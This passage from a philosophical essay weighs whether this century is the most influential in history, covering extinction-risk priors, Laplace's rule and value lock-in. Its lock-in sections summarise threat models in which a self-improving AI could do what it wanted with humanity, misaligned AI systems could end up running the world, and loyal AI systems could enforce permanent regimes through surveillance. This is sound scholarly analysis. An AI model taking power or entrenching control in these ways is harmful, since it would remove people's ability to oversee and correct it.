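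Kiely compared the correct prior with the one MacAskill's method gives in two models, each with a limit of 1,000 centuries. In the first, the risk of extinction is 10 per cent in the first century and zero after that until the thousandth, when humanity certainly dies out. The correct prior that the first century is the most influential is about 10.09 per cent. MacAskill's method gives about 0.11 per cent, or 1.1 per cent if only the first tenth of the future can contain the most influential century. Both figures must be wrong, because the prior cannot be lower than the 10 per cent risk of extinction in the first century. In the second model, the risk is 1 per cent in every century. The correct prior is then about 4.65 per cent, while MacAskill's method gives about 1 per cent because humanity lasts 100 centuries on average. The gap is much smaller in this model because humanity's possible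 lifespans are less sharply divided between very short and very long.

Mogensen's example uses people instead of centuries. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential people alive now or in the future. The prior for any one of us is therefore at least a tenth of that, or 1 in 77,000. This is about 13 trillion times MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

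The correction helps less when the comparison includes the past. With a 10 per cent extinction risk and 2,000 earlier centuries, a uniform prior gives this century about a 1 in 20,000 chance of being the most influential of all time. Counting by lives instead of centuries, with Ord's figure of one in 20, raises this chance to at least half a per cent. A 10 per cent extinction risk therefore makes the hinge of history claim fairly likely when this century is compared only with later ones, but the all-time claim would need a further reason to think that people now have unusual influence.

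### Whether the claim should include a vast future

MacAskill accepted Kiely's correction and saw that most of the resulting probability would come from futures with few people. He replied that being the most influential person in such a future matters much less than being the most influential in one with an enormous population, so longtermists should assume the enormous population and use a uniform prior within it.

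In his 2020 restatement, he asked how likely it is that this century is the most influential *and* that humanity has a vast future. In the example with ten million more centuries, the prior for the combined claim is 90 per cent of about 1 in 10 million, or roughly 9 in 100 million. The 10 per cent chance of extinction this century no longer adds to the prior.

MacAskill does not think this takes him far from Parfit's view. He suggests that Parfit would have accepted a conditional claim that if civilisation survives the next few centuries, we are among the most influential of the trillions upon trillions of people who will ever live. As far as MacAskill knows, Parfit never said how likely survival was. MacAskill finds it hard to believe that humanity is extremely likely to destroy itself. If Parfit agreed, MacAskill argues, he would have put the probability that civilisation survives and that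 we are among the most influential people at more than 10 per cent, and MacAskill would be disputing something Parfit believed.

Mogensen objects that this changes the subject. On MacAskill's version, anyone who knew they lived at the hinge of history would also know that humanity would not die out for a very long time, so they would see "zero urgency" in reducing the risk of extinction this century. But Parfit called the hinge of history humanity's most dangerous period, and on his view reducing that risk is especially urgent then.

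MacAskill's version does make sense in hindsight. A historian in the distant future could say that humanity survived because of people in the twenty-first century. But people deciding now how much to do about extinction can't assume that humanity will survive.

Mogensen suggests that MacAskill could fix the definition by requiring the *expected* future population, rather than the actual one, to be astronomical. People who think extinction is a serious danger could accept this, because even a modest chance of a vast future makes the expected population vast. But the argument for a tiny prior then fails. The prior is again the expected value of 1/*N*, which even a modest chance of early extinction keeps fairly high.

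Kiely raised a related objection to ignoring short futures. Humanity might soon face a challenge like the Great Filter, a hypothetical obstacle that stops most life from spreading through the galaxy. If people overcome it, life may flourish for billions of years; otherwise, humanity will die out fairly soon. Altruists who save their resources instead of addressing the challenge may end up in a short future, but their choice will still have been enormously important because they could have made the future long.

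Suppose the risk of extinction this century is 10 per cent and altruists can reduce it to 9 per cent. Out of 100 equally likely cases, humanity survives in 90 and dies out in nine whatever the altruists do. In the remaining case, humanity survives only if they act, so that is the only case where they can do any good for its survival. Their choice determines whether that case counts as a vast future or a short one, so they cannot set aside the short futures before deciding.

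A low prior is reasonable if MacAskill is asking how likely this century is to be the most influential in a very long history. But he can't conclude from it that people have little influence in a century when they might prevent extinction. The prior leaves out the futures in which they fail to prevent it, so it doesn't measure how much good they could do by trying.

### Extinction that nobody could prevent

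The extinction argument also has the weakness that it counts this century as the most influential in the forward-looking comparison whenever humanity dies out in it, even if nobody could have changed that outcome. MacAskill argues that what matters is an unusual ability to reduce the risk. He writes that a high risk nobody could reduce would be of historical interest but would not help anyone decide how to act.

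If a supervolcano had killed everyone in 1650, the seventeenth century would have been humanity's last. It would have had great total importance because what happened in it determined humanity's entire future. But nobody then understood the danger or could have stopped it. The century would have ranked first in the forward-looking comparison only because nobody lived after it.

Influence can also be high when the risk of extinction is low. One commenter imagined that asteroids and supervolcanoes were the main threats. Before the twentieth century, people could do little about them. After the twenty-first, humanity might have settled enough of space to survive either. People living in between could study the threats, deflect asteroids or speed up settlement. They might have more influence over humanity's survival than anyone before or after them, even if extinction was less likely in their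 time than at any other.

A century's rank is therefore a poor guide to how much people in it can do. Another commenter on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* pointed out that short futures in which people can do little score highly when centuries are only ranked, but badly when the measure is how much good people can expect to do. MacAskill's answer to Kiely is persuasive for these futures, because people who are the most influential only because few others come after them have no special reason to act. It fails for futures that are short because people missed a chance to make them long.

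Being able to reduce the risk is not enough either. In his 2019 post, MacAskill says that efforts to prevent extinction must be unusually cost-effective, perhaps because few other people are making them. If thousands of well-funded organisations were already fighting a preventable danger, one more altruist might have little to add.

It is also unclear whether preventing extinction counts as influence, because MacAskill's definition excludes investment. One commenter called reducing extinction risk "the mother of all punting strategies", since it leaves all later decisions to people who would otherwise never have existed. If that makes it investment, even a century in which people could save humanity might have little influence. The reply was that saving humanity benefits every later generation directly, whereas investment does good mainly through the people alive at the most influential time.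 This seems the better reading, since MacAskill treats preventing extinction as one of the main ways people could be influential.

### When the decisive choices came earlier

Even if humanity goes extinct this century and could have prevented it, this century may not be the most influential. In a footnote to his chapter, MacAskill says that times before a lock-in could be very influential if people then had a chance to prevent extinction or to shape the values of those alive for the lock-in. The same reasoning applies to extinction, because the best opportunity to prevent it may come long before it happens.

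Engineered diseases are a possible example. Commenters on the 2019 post noted that people at the 1975 Asilomar conference seriously discussed the possibility of engineering dangerous pathogens, and that the Soviet weapons programme was working on them in the 1970s and 1980s. If such a pathogen kills everyone in 2080, the best time to prevent it may have been while the research was still confined to a few laboratories. That would support Shulman's view that people around 1960 had better opportunities than we do. The twentieth century could then be the most influential, even though humanity survived it.

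Ord's wording allows for this kind of delay. He said that if the next century were the last, *this century or the next* might well be the most influential. Someone who accepts his claim can therefore think that extinction in the twenty-second century would make the twenty-first the most influential. For the same reason, extinction in the twenty-first century would not be conclusive evidence that the twenty-first is the most influential, since an earlier century might have been more influential. The exception is the forward-looking comparison, which leaves out earlier centuries.

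These doubts weaken Ord's objection to the prior but fall far short of answering it. Suppose there is a 10 per cent risk of extinction this century. Suppose also that, if humanity does die out, there is only a 1 in 5 chance both that the extinction was preventable and that people in this century had a better opportunity to affect the long-run future than anyone before them. The hinge of history claim would then have a probability of at least 2 per cent, which is 20,000 times the original prior of 1 in a million.

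### Certain extinction and preventable risk

Learning that humanity will go extinct this century would make this century more likely to be the most influential, because there would be no people in later centuries to have more influence. Learning that humanity might go extinct, and that people can reduce the risk, would also make this more likely, but because people alive now would have more influence.

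Someone who knew for certain that humanity would be extinct by 2100 would also know that every attempt to prevent it would fail. They could still help people who live before then, but there would be no one to help afterward. C. S. Lewis made a similar point in *The Abolition of Man*, in a passage that MacAskill quotes in the 2019 post. Lewis wrote that the closer a generation lives to the end of the species, the less power it has over the future, because so few people come after it.

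Lewis's reasoning doesn't apply to a generation that can postpone extinction. A generation that knows it is the last can improve only the rest of its own century, while one that can reduce the risk of extinction can make future centuries more likely. Suppose again that extinction would prevent ten million future centuries, and that people can reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent. The expected gain is one per cent of ten million, or 100,000 centuries of human history.

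The difference also matters for the choice between spending and investing. Suppose a donor in the next century could do twice as much good with the same resources as a donor today, leaving aside any investment growth. If there is a 10 per cent chance that humanity dies out first, passing the resources on is worth 1.8 times as much as spending them now. Today's donor should still wait, even though this century has at least a 10 per cent chance of being the most influential in the forward-looking comparison. Here, an extinction risk that nobody can change acts as a modest discount on the value of saving, as it does in Trammell's model.

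If spending now can reduce the risk of extinction, the donor also has to count that benefit, because money saved for the next century cannot prevent extinction in this one. Waiting makes sense only if saving the money can be expected to do more good than spending it now to reduce the risk, even after accounting for the chance that nobody survives to use it.

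## If values or institutions are permanently locked in this century

Unlike extinction, lock-in might leave trillions of people living in later centuries, but none of those centuries could be the most influential. Someone born a million years into a locked-in civilisation could still comfort a neighbour or cure a disease, but couldn't change which values governed the centuries after them.

Lock-in is harder than extinction for MacAskill to set aside. His version of the hinge of history claim excludes futures that end early, but it includes futures with an early lock-in, because they can contain as many people as one without a lock-in. If a lock-in this century would make people alive now the most influential, then a serious chance of lock-in means a serious chance that his version of the claim is true. Ord objects that tiny priors rule out too much, and MacAskill's answer for extinction does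 not work for lock-in.

Even if humans went extinct, another civilisation might eventually replace ours. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, written for Forethought, MacAskill estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that another species would rebuild civilisation if humans died out but most other mammals survived. If no species on Earth did so, he gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances were exactly one half, there would be a 75 per cent chance that some civilisation would replace ours. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who controls this part of the universe, which a lock-in can also determine.

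### From one dominant age to superintelligence

C. S. Lewis described something close to lock-in in *The Abolition of Man* (1943), which MacAskill quotes in *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*. Lewis argued that each generation has some power over its successors and weakens the power of its predecessors by breaking with their traditions. He imagined "one dominant age", placed in the hundredth century AD for the sake of argument, that would resist all earlier ages most successfully and control all later ones. If people in that age could make their descendants into whatever they pleased, the descendants would be weaker than their ancestors, even if they inherited wonderful machines, because the dominant age would already have determined how they used them. Lewis's reasoning suggests that one century could dominate the rest, but gives no reason to think it is ours.

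MacAskill credits Shulman with a similar view that does point to the present. On this view, the pivotal moment comes when people learn to engineer the motivations and values of the next generation, and that moment is close. They might do this through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky tie the decisive moment to the invention of an AI that can improve its own intelligence. As MacAskill describes their view, people will build one in the coming decades or centuries. Each improvement would make it better at finding the next, so within days or weeks it might surpass the combined intelligence of humanity. It could then do what it wanted with humanity and spread to the stars. It would use every resource within reach according to people's preferences if they had managed to control it, and according to its own goals if they had not. Bostrom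 called superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face", whether people succeed or fail.

MacAskill argued in the chapter that anyone who finds the hinge of history claim hard to believe must reject this story, because the story implies the claim. The inference is valid, but like Ord's argument about extinction, it can also be reversed. Anyone who thinks the story is fairly likely, and that people now can affect the outcome, must give the claim a fair chance of being true. Anyone assessing the claim therefore has to weigh the details of how a lock-in would work as well as the prior.

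### How a lock-in could last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) makes the most detailed case that lock-in is possible. It assumes only artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. The argument doesn't require AI to become superintelligent in weeks.

Finnveden and colleagues call a feature of the future locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have a real chance afterwards. Ord had required that the feature be almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it is often unclear what rulers "can" do, for instance when someone has designed them never to want a change. Other people are affected in the same way whether such rulers are unable to change course or merely certain not to. But the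 wider definition also covers a society that has thought hard about its values and is unlikely to change its mind but remains open to it. People in such a society may still have some influence.

A lasting institution would first need a lasting record of its purpose. Writing has preserved much of what the Bible's writers believed, but nobody can ask them about a moral problem that new technology creates. With AGI, people could store an entire mind that had studied the institution's goals in detail, then consult it whenever a new problem arose. In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill compares this to raising the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask them what the United States Constitution means.

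Copying errors need not build up in such a record. Suppose a computer stores each piece of data in three places and goes by the majority. If each copy has an independent chance *p* of 1 in 1,000 of being wrong, the majority is wrong only when at least two copies are:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 3 in a million. With five copies, the chance falls to about 1 in 100 million. Each extra pair of copies makes an error hundreds of times less likely, so a little more storage buys a great deal of time, provided the computer keeps repairing the damaged copies. One earthquake could destroy all the copies in a building, but the institution could keep others around the world.

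Error correction keeps a system running its program correctly, but a correctly running system can still change its values as it learns. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and if an AGI's values are similar, new experiences could shift them. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes several safeguards. The institution could restart an unchanged copy of the original mind for each important decision. It could describe the same situation to several copies in different ways and check whether they agree. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more. A very cautious institution could forbid any philosophy or technology that might raise doubts about its goals.

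The institution would also have to enforce its rule. If it started with unchallenged economic and military power, it could staff its army, police and industry with loyal AI systems, so it wouldn't depend on human soldiers who might change sides. It could also use AI to watch everyone. In 2022, renting hardware that probably matched the computing power of a human brain cost about 10 dollars an hour, and Finnveden and colleagues expected the price to fall. They think far less surveillance might be enough, as long as it kept people from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or escaping into space. Natural disasters would pose little danger to an institution whose machines had copies everywhere and didn't need sunlight.

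Lock-in may not require a single world power. MacAskill suggests in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that two countries could have their AI systems enforce a permanent treaty. Space settlement might also fix who owns what. If star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, whoever reaches one first could keep it indefinitely. A few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would probably supply enough energy to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, so the first division of space could come soon after the technology exists.

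He also describes ways for people to preserve their values without an enforcer. Rulers might stop their own ageing or make copies of themselves. He imagines Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of his own mind. People might also design their descendants to share their values, so a regime would have no rebels to suppress. Values could be preserved this way in a democracy too. If moral progress depends on new generations questioning old beliefs, parents could unintentionally end it by designing their children to agree with them.

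### Doubts about permanence

MacAskill uses a roulette wheel to show that a long period of change can end. The ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. This is his answer to the objection that no government has come close to lasting a million years, which seems like strong evidence that none will. The comparison doesn't show that human history is like this. That depends on what has brought governments down and whether the same things would bring down a government run by AGI.

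Finnveden and colleagues discuss foreign intervention, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion as threats to a lasting regime. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before foreign armies destroyed it, but a world government would have no foreign enemies. Printing helped Protestantism spread, but once people have made every important invention, no new technology will upset the social order. Loyal AI systems would make a successful rebellion very unlikely.

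The evidence on how much rulers' deaths contribute to political change is mixed. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But *AGI and Lock-in* also mentions an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which suggests that the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years if nobody aged. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so a longer life would matter mainly to rulers already safe from their rivals.

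The case for lock-in is weakest on whether the AI systems' values would stay the same. Finnveden and colleagues think the arguments about storing information and preventing attacks are solid, but admit that they can't rule out every way in which values might drift. They also assume that people will learn to make AI systems pursue the goals they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. If people fail, AI systems with other goals would probably run the world, so the failure wouldn't leave the future open for humans to decide.

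Competition may also settle values in a way that nobody chose. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), a reply to MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, the economist Robin Hanson complained that MacAskill's use of "value lock-in" mixes up different things. Values could stop changing because one power prevents change, or because the groups with the values best suited to survival have outcompeted everyone else. In the second case, people would have had little say over the result, and the century when it happened need not have been influential. Similarly, if careful moral reflection leads nearly everyone to the same conclusions, the final values would be permanent, but it would matter much less who had been in charge.

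Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could stay stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could give up growth and new technology altogether. They think it is more likely than not that a civilisation could stay stable for a trillion years if no alien civilisation interferes, and they say the arguments support at least a 20 per cent chance that this is possible.

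The hinge of history claim depends heavily on how long the lock-in lasts. If humanity survives for a million centuries, a lock-in of a million years covers only 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, and any of the other 99 per cent could still be more influential than ours. For a donor today, though, a million-year lock-in is effectively permanent, because no fund is likely to survive that long under rulers who control all the resources. A long but temporary lock-in can therefore make this century the most influential one a donor can reach, even if it is not the most influential ever.

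### Why people might choose it

*AGI and Lock-in* mostly argues that lock-in is possible and says much less about whether it is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would want to create an institution they could never change, even if they changed their minds.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that somebody is fairly likely to try to lock in their values or institutions. Rulers have often used violence to remove competing beliefs. Pope Innocent III, for example, launched a crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. It killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. People with better motives might also want to make some rules permanent, such as a ban on weapons that could destroy civilisation. If AI made the world change very quickly, leaders might need much more stable institutions just to stay safe for the rest of their lives.

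Lock-in could happen in stages. A world government might first secure its power for 10 years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He thinks such a process could begin today, before anyone has the technology to complete it.

The process works only if the government becomes safer at each stage. Reaching a million years in this way takes 17 stages. If the government has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all is

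$$0.9^{17} \approx 0.17$$

If a government has a 99 per cent chance of staying in power at each stage, its chance of lasting through all of them is about 84 per cent. Permanent lock-in therefore requires more than a high chance of surviving the next period. The technology for controlling people and AI systems would have to improve faster than new dangers appeared, which is plausible if the government has no rivals but much less so if it does.

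### When later people keep some influence

A lock-in could leave later people with some choices. Suppose a later century would have had five times as much influence as this one, and a lock-in this century removes 95 per cent of it. The later century then has

$$5 \times (1 - 0.95) = 0.25$$

or a quarter of this century's influence. The lock-in has reversed their order even though it was incomplete. Removing anything over 80 per cent would have done so.

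A partial lock-in makes this century the most influential only if it reduces the influence of every later century to below ours. If a later century would have had *k* times our influence, the lock-in has to remove more than 1 − 1/*k* of it. For example, a century that would have had 100 times our influence could lose 95 per cent of it and still have five times as much as we do.

The amount of influence lost will also vary from century to century. A permanent ban on weapons of mass destruction would leave later people with less to do about extinction, but they could still argue about values and change their laws. A fixed constitution might settle most political questions and still allow altruists to buy distant solar systems cheaply. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests it might be good to protect an institution against every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as voting or moral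 reflection. Later generations would then keep much of their influence, even though the institution would be very hard to overthrow.

The ranking also doesn't settle whether to save. In the example, the same resources do four times as much good now as in the later century, but an investment that grows by 5 per cent a year quadruples in about 28 years. Waiting could therefore still be better if the new order let the fund survive and its owners spend it as they wished. A lock-in that fixed only a few moral rules might allow this, but one that fixed who controlled resources probably would not.

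### Who decides what becomes permanent

Almost everything about the future can be decided in a century when most people have no say in the outcome. Suppose a lock-in in one century settles 90 per cent of the future's value, but a unit of resources changes the chance of a good result by only 1 in 10 billion. Another century settles just 5 per cent of the value, but a unit of resources changes the chance by 1 in 100 million. The unit does more than five times as much good in the second century, even though the first has far greater total importance.

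The most likely routes to lock-in may leave altruists with very little influence. MacAskill expects rapid progress in AI to give one country or alliance far more power than the others, because even a small lead would quickly grow. If a few officials or company directors then decided what became permanent, everyone else's money and arguments might have almost no effect. He also notes that altruists who care about the distant future may lose an advantage when technology changes quickly. In a stable world they can fund neglected projects that take centuries to produce results, but nobody can plan such projects well if the world is about to change beyond recognition.

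Some evidence suggests that outsiders can matter if they start early. MacAskill attended the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2012 and 2013, and thought the work was too speculative to have much effect. He told 80,000 Hours that he had been wrong, because the book's ideas shaped how people discuss AI. This shows that a few researchers can change a debate, but it is harder to tell whether they made a good outcome more likely, which is what influence requires.

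Altruists would also have to know what to aim for. When asked to imagine a good society of humans and trillions of AI systems, MacAskill said, "I have no clue what that good society looks like." If even a moral philosopher who works on the problem doesn't know, people alive now may have less influence over a lock-in than the stakes suggest. They might still do a lot of good by preventing or delaying a lock-in, which would leave the choice to people who understood it better.

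Earlier generations may have more influence than the generation that locks in values or institutions. MacAskill gives the example of the American Founding Fathers, who wrote liberal values into a constitution that has lasted more than two centuries. If the United States were the first country to build superintelligent AI and based permanent institutions on those values, the Founders would have steered the long-run future in a direction they wanted, and the eighteenth century might have been more influential than the twenty-first.

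This is only a possibility, and it depends on the United States winning the race and its leaders then keeping those values. But it shows that the hinge of history claim requires people this century to resist the past as well as control the future, as people do in Lewis's dominant age. If they merely made inherited values permanent, they would control the future without having resisted the past. This makes no difference to the forward-looking comparison, which excludes the Founders' era.

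### Why this century rather than a later one

Some arguments for lock-in don't favour any particular century. Finnveden and colleagues point out that if society has the same chance each year of entering a state it can't leave, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. This is a reason to expect lock-in at some time over millions of years, but Lewis's hundredth century would be as good a guess as ours.

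Economic growth gives a reason to look closer to the present. The world economy is growing by about 3.5 per cent a year, and MacAskill, following an argument of Hanson's, shows that even 2 per cent can't continue for long:

$$1.02^{10{,}000} \approx 10^{86}$$

If the economy kept growing at 2 per cent a year, it would be 10^86 times its present size after 10,000 years. The galaxy has about 10^67 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^19 economies as large as today's. Even one present-day economy per atom is absurd, and the economy would reach that point in about 7,800 years. The present rate of growth can therefore last for only a tiny part of any very long history.

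According to MacAskill, the strongest argument that we live at an unusually influential time is that technology is advancing unusually fast. The faster it advances, the more people invent each century, and the more likely they are to invent something that decides the future. Even someone who thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of unusually fast growth should think there is a 10 per cent chance that it falls in the current one, which lasts about 10,000 years.

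He again replies that this singles out the next few thousand years, not this century. Dividing the 10 per cent equally among 100 centuries gives each 0.1 per cent. He also cites evidence that growth in the richest countries is slowing, and that falling birth rates may slow it further by 2100. The critical inventions could therefore be many centuries away.

This reply works well if growth stays steady or slows, but not if it speeds up. In a comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that growth has become thousands of times faster over human history, and that if it became ten times faster again, one century could bring more growth than all of history so far. He thought people had often wrongly assumed that little would happen in a short period, even when it had room for a great deal of growth.

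The rate of economic growth can greatly change the probability that the technology for lock-in arrives this century. The economy would have to double about 223 times to reach the size of one present-day economy per atom. Suppose, for illustration, that the technology is equally likely to arrive during any of these doublings. At 2 per cent growth, the economy doubles about three times a century, so the chance that the technology arrives this century is a little over 1 per cent. At 20 per cent growth, it doubles about 26 times, and the chance is about 12 per cent. Dividing the probability equally among centuries makes sense only if the amount of change is about the same in each century.

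Growth has been fairly stable for the last hundred years, so anyone who expects it to speed up needs to explain why. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, points to AI in his "most important century" series. He argues that AI could transform the world economy within decades and soon lead to a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy, possibly in a form that stays fixed for billions of years.

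In *Weak point in “most important century”* (2021), Karnofsky called lock-in one of the weakest parts of his series. He described his own treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" and said that it was supported only by some informal notes by Riedel, not by a detailed technical report. *AGI and Lock-in*, which Riedel co-authored, appeared two years later and supplied much of the missing detail about whether lock-in is possible. It doesn't show that people will build lasting institutions soon after AGI, and it says that developing AI with the right kind of stability could take longer. Karnofsky also uses "most important" to mean a century's total importance, and a century could be important in that sense with or without giving an individual altruist much influence.

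### How far MacAskill has changed his mind

MacAskill has given up much of his scepticism, because detailed reasoning about causes has predicted events better than his own appeals to broad trends. The successes he listed for 80,000 Hours were the early spread of Covid-19, the timing of a vaccine, solar power and progress in AI. He wished he had made the comparison more formally, and he acknowledged that superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, do not share many of his current views.

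These successes show that detailed reasoning can predict a sharp change in a trend, which MacAskill seemed to doubt in his earlier argument. But they are limited evidence, because they concern events a few years ahead and he chose them after the fact from people he already followed. None tested a prediction about how long values or institutions would last.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a few years, forcing people to make many decisions that are hard to reverse. MacAskill said in the interview that even a thousand years of progress in a decade was possible. If so, inventions he had once expected to be spread over many centuries could all arrive in this one, and his reply to the growth argument would be much weaker.

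He now expects events this century to reduce the variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes differ, so he is predicting that much of what is now undecided will be settled by 2100. He attributes most of the reduction to things other than extinction or AI systems taking power from humans. His estimate is not necessarily a one-third chance of lock-in, because an event certain to remove a third of the variance would reduce the expected variance by as much as a one-third chance of settling everything.

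The estimate concerns total importance, and MacAskill hasn't shown that an altruist can do more good with a unit of resources now than at any other time. In January 2026 he and Mia Taylor published *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, which is listed in Forethought's *William MacAskill* profile. His old argument that later people will know more also still applies, in modified form. If AI brings a century of progress in a decade, those better-informed people may be only ten years away. This century could then be the most influential, and a donor might still do better to wait until the 2030s.

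AI forecasts made in 2026 differ widely, and they predict what AI will be able to do rather than whether lock-in will occur. In July 2026, the forecasting website Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding definition in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100, and put the arrival at 2050 if it did. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin found the year's evidence less decisive than it first appears, partly because AI models still struggle with messy real-world tasks. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes 14 common mistakes in such forecasts.

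Getting from these forecasts to a probability for the hinge of history claim requires two more estimates. Suppose AGI has an 80 per cent chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 30 per cent chance of leading to a permanent lock-in by 2100. The chance of an AGI lock-in this century is then 24 per cent. If such a lock-in would have a 20 per cent chance of making this century the most influential, given the doubts about who would have a say, it adds 4.8 percentage points to the probability of the claim. The 30 and 20 per cent figures are only illustrations, but halving either would halve the result. If AGI arrived in 2050 instead of 2032, the result would change only because there would be less time for a lock-in before the century ends.

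## If every century carries an unknown chance of extinction or lock-in

Nobody knows whether a decisive event will happen this century, in ten thousand years or never. Once humanity has died out or locked in its values, no later century can contain that event. This effect, called pre-emption, favours early centuries even if none of them is special. Someone with no evidence about the timing might choose a uniform prior, which treats every century alike, but that prior leaves out pre-emption. In the discussion under *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Ord used pre-emption to build a prior that makes the hinge of history claim thousands of times as likely as MacAskill's prior does.

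### When the risk is known

Let *h* be the hazard rate, the chance that a decisive event happens in a century if none has happened before. For the event to come in century *k*, humanity must first get through *k* − 1 centuries without one:

$$P(\text{the event comes in century } k) = h(1-h)^{k-1}$$

If the hazard rate is 1 per cent per century, the chance that extinction or lock-in happens in the first century is 1 per cent. The chance that it happens in the hundredth is 0.37 per cent, and in the thousandth about 4 in 10 million. People in the thousandth century would face the same danger as people in the first, but humanity is very unlikely to get that far with its future still undecided. There is an even chance that extinction or lock-in happens within 69 centuries.

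Shulman made the same point about a risk of 1 in 1,000 per year. At that rate, extinction or lock-in will almost certainly happen within a million years. Since the event can happen only once, its average chance per year over that period is at most 1 in a million, a thousandth of the chance for this year.

Pre-emption matters even if a later century is more dangerous. Lewis imagined a 1 per cent extinction risk this century and a 10 per cent risk in the next. He thought altruists should still give this century somewhat more than its share of attention, because people can deal with the larger danger only if they survive the smaller one.

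One commenter argued that total ignorance leads to a constant hazard rate. If you woke up tomorrow knowing nothing about the world, you would give some probability to the most important time coming within ten days. If you woke up a century later, equally ignorant except for knowing that it hadn't come yet, you should give the same probability to it coming within the next ten days. Only a constant rate meets this condition, but the condition doesn't determine what the rate is.

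### When the risk is unknown

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to estimate an unknown rate. He began by treating every value of *h* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The chance of *n* uneventful centuries in a row is (1 − *h*)^*n*, which is much higher when *h* is low, so each quiet century is evidence for a low rate. The chance that the next century is decisive is the average of *h*, weighting each value by how well it fits the record:

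$$\frac{\int_0^1 h(1-h)^n\,dh}{\int_0^1 (1-h)^n\,dh} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. Before any centuries have been observed, it gives a 1 in 2 chance of extinction or lock-in in the next century. After one century without either, the chance is 1 in 3, and after 98 it is 1 in 100.

The philosopher of science John Norton recounts how Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or about 1.8 million days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reported that Ord had presented the rule at a seminar there as a simple way to set a prior for events that have never happened.

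Ord slightly prefers a version named after the British statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to hazard rates near 0 and 1 than to those in between. In symbols, the weight on each rate is proportional to 1/√(*h*(1 − *h*)). Averaging in the same way gives

$$\frac{1}{2n+2}$$

or about half of Laplace's figure when the record is long.

If none of humanity's 2,000 centuries so far contained a decisive event, Laplace's rule gives this century a 1 in 2,002 chance of containing one, and Jeffreys's version gives 1 in 4,002. Both are far higher than MacAskill's original prior of 1 in a million.

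Not knowing the rate also changes how quickly the chances fall. On Laplace's rule, counting from the very first century, the chance that the event comes in century *k* is

$$\frac{1}{k(k+1)}$$

If the rate is unknown, the chance that extinction or lock-in first happens in the ten-thousandth century is about 1 in 100 million. With a known rate of 1 per cent per century, it would be less than 1 in 10^45. The chance falls more slowly when the rate is unknown because, if humanity gets that far without either event, the rate was probably very low all along.

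On Laplace's rule, the event has a 91 per cent chance of coming in the first ten centuries, 8 per cent in the next 90 and 0.9 per cent in the 900 after that. Ord described his prior as giving the event an equal chance of coming in each of these periods, but the chances are equal only if humanity reaches the start of each period with its future still open. The event then has roughly a 90 per cent chance of coming before the number of centuries has grown tenfold.

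After 2,000 centuries without extinction or lock-in, the rule gives this century a 1 in 2,002 chance of containing the event, only slightly higher than the next century's chance of about 1 in 2,004. Pre-emption can make a serious difference to a donor choosing between the two centuries only if this century counts for much more than one two-thousandth of history.

### Counting lives instead of centuries

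Ord would count completed lifetimes, which makes this century about a twentieth of human history. The chance of a decisive event this century is then about 5 per cent under Laplace's rule and 2.5 per cent under Jeffreys's version.

That share looks slightly low. Mogensen's population figures would raise the two estimates to nearly 8 and 4 per cent, and counting years of life would raise them to roughly 7 to 14 and 3.5 to 7 per cent. Ord's figures are therefore conservative for anyone who accepts his way of measuring time.

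This century's lead over later ones is also larger if you count lives. If 100 billion people have lived so far and each coming century adds 10 billion, Laplace's rule gives this century a 9.1 per cent chance of containing the event. The next two centuries have chances of 7.6 and 6.4 per cent. The event has an even chance of happening within ten centuries, which is about as far ahead as a donor can hope to send money.

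Whether to count lives or centuries depends on the danger. Asteroids don't strike more often when more people are alive, so the chance of about 1 in 2,000 from counting centuries suits natural disasters better. Counting lives is better suited to weapons and new ways of controlling people, because a larger population can produce more inventors and more rulers who might misuse their inventions.

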